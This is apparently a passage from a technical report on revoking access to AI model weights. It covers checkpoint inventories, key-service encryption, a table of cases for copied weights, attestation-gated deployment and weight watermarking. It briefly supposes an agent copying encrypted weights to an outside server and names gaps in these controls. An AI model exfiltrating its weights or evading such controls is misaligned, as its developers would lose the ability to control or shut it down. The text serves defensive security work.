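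A search is likely to miss some copies when there are many. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every six hours for 90 days and keeps three copies of each, for a total of 1,080 copies. If a search finds each copy with 99% probability, it will miss about 11 on average. The chance of finding them all is about 1 in 50,000.

The developer therefore needs an inventory before anything goes wrong. For each checkpoint, it should record:

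- the model it came from and any models derived from it
- every place where a copy is stored or running
- the key that decrypts it
- the people, agents and programs that may query, run, modify or read it

People forget to update inventories of checkpoints, so it is safer to have the key service keep one automatically. If the storage system encrypts every checkpoint when saving it, and only the key service can unlock it, nobody can load a checkpoint that isn't in the service's records. The developer can then block a whole model family by having the service refuse all its keys, which also makes forgotten copies unusable without anyone having to find them. Models that are already running still have to be stopped, but the developer can use the service's log to see which machines received a key.

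This fails for checkpoints that someone saved without encryption, perhaps to make an experiment easier. Searching for those checkpoints is still worthwhile, and so is forbidding research machines from loading any unencrypted model of that size.

### Whether revocation is over once someone has copied the weights

People often say that nobody can take back a model once its weights have leaked. This is true of a readable copy on a machine that the developer doesn't control. Its owner can run the model without contacting the developer, so no credential, key or approval is left to withdraw. It is not true of every copy:

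| What has left | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Readable weights | Nothing that stops the copy from running |
| Encrypted weights and an unlocked key | Nothing, because the holder can decrypt them |
| Encrypted weights without a key | Withhold or destroy the key |
| Encrypted weights on a machine that has to request the key | Refuse the next request and wait for the machine to stop or restart |
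| Part of the weights | Cut off access before the rest leaves |

If an agent copies encrypted weights to an outside server but never gets the key, the developer can still make the copy useless by re-encrypting its own files and destroying the old key, as it would for a copied customer database. If the developer keeps the old key, even securely, whoever has the copy can hold on to it for years and decrypt it if the key is ever stolen.

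Developers can use the same principle to put weights on other people's machines deliberately. Gekker and colleagues describe a company running a closed model on its own servers while the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer sends encrypted files and releases the key only after attestation. If the contract ends, the developer refuses to release the key again. This works only if the customer can't extract the weights from the accelerator. But the customer has physical possession of the accelerator, and current manufacturers don't claim to prevent this kind of physical attack.

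Revoking access is still useful after someone has taken a readable copy of the weights. The thief may have only one checkpoint, and revocation prevents them from using the same access to take the next, more capable one. It also ends their access to the training code and data they would need to improve the stolen model.

The developer can also try to trace a leaked model. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. They could still read it without errors after a short period of further training. If a model turned up elsewhere, the watermark could help the developer identify the machine it came from and cut off anyone who still had access through it. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.
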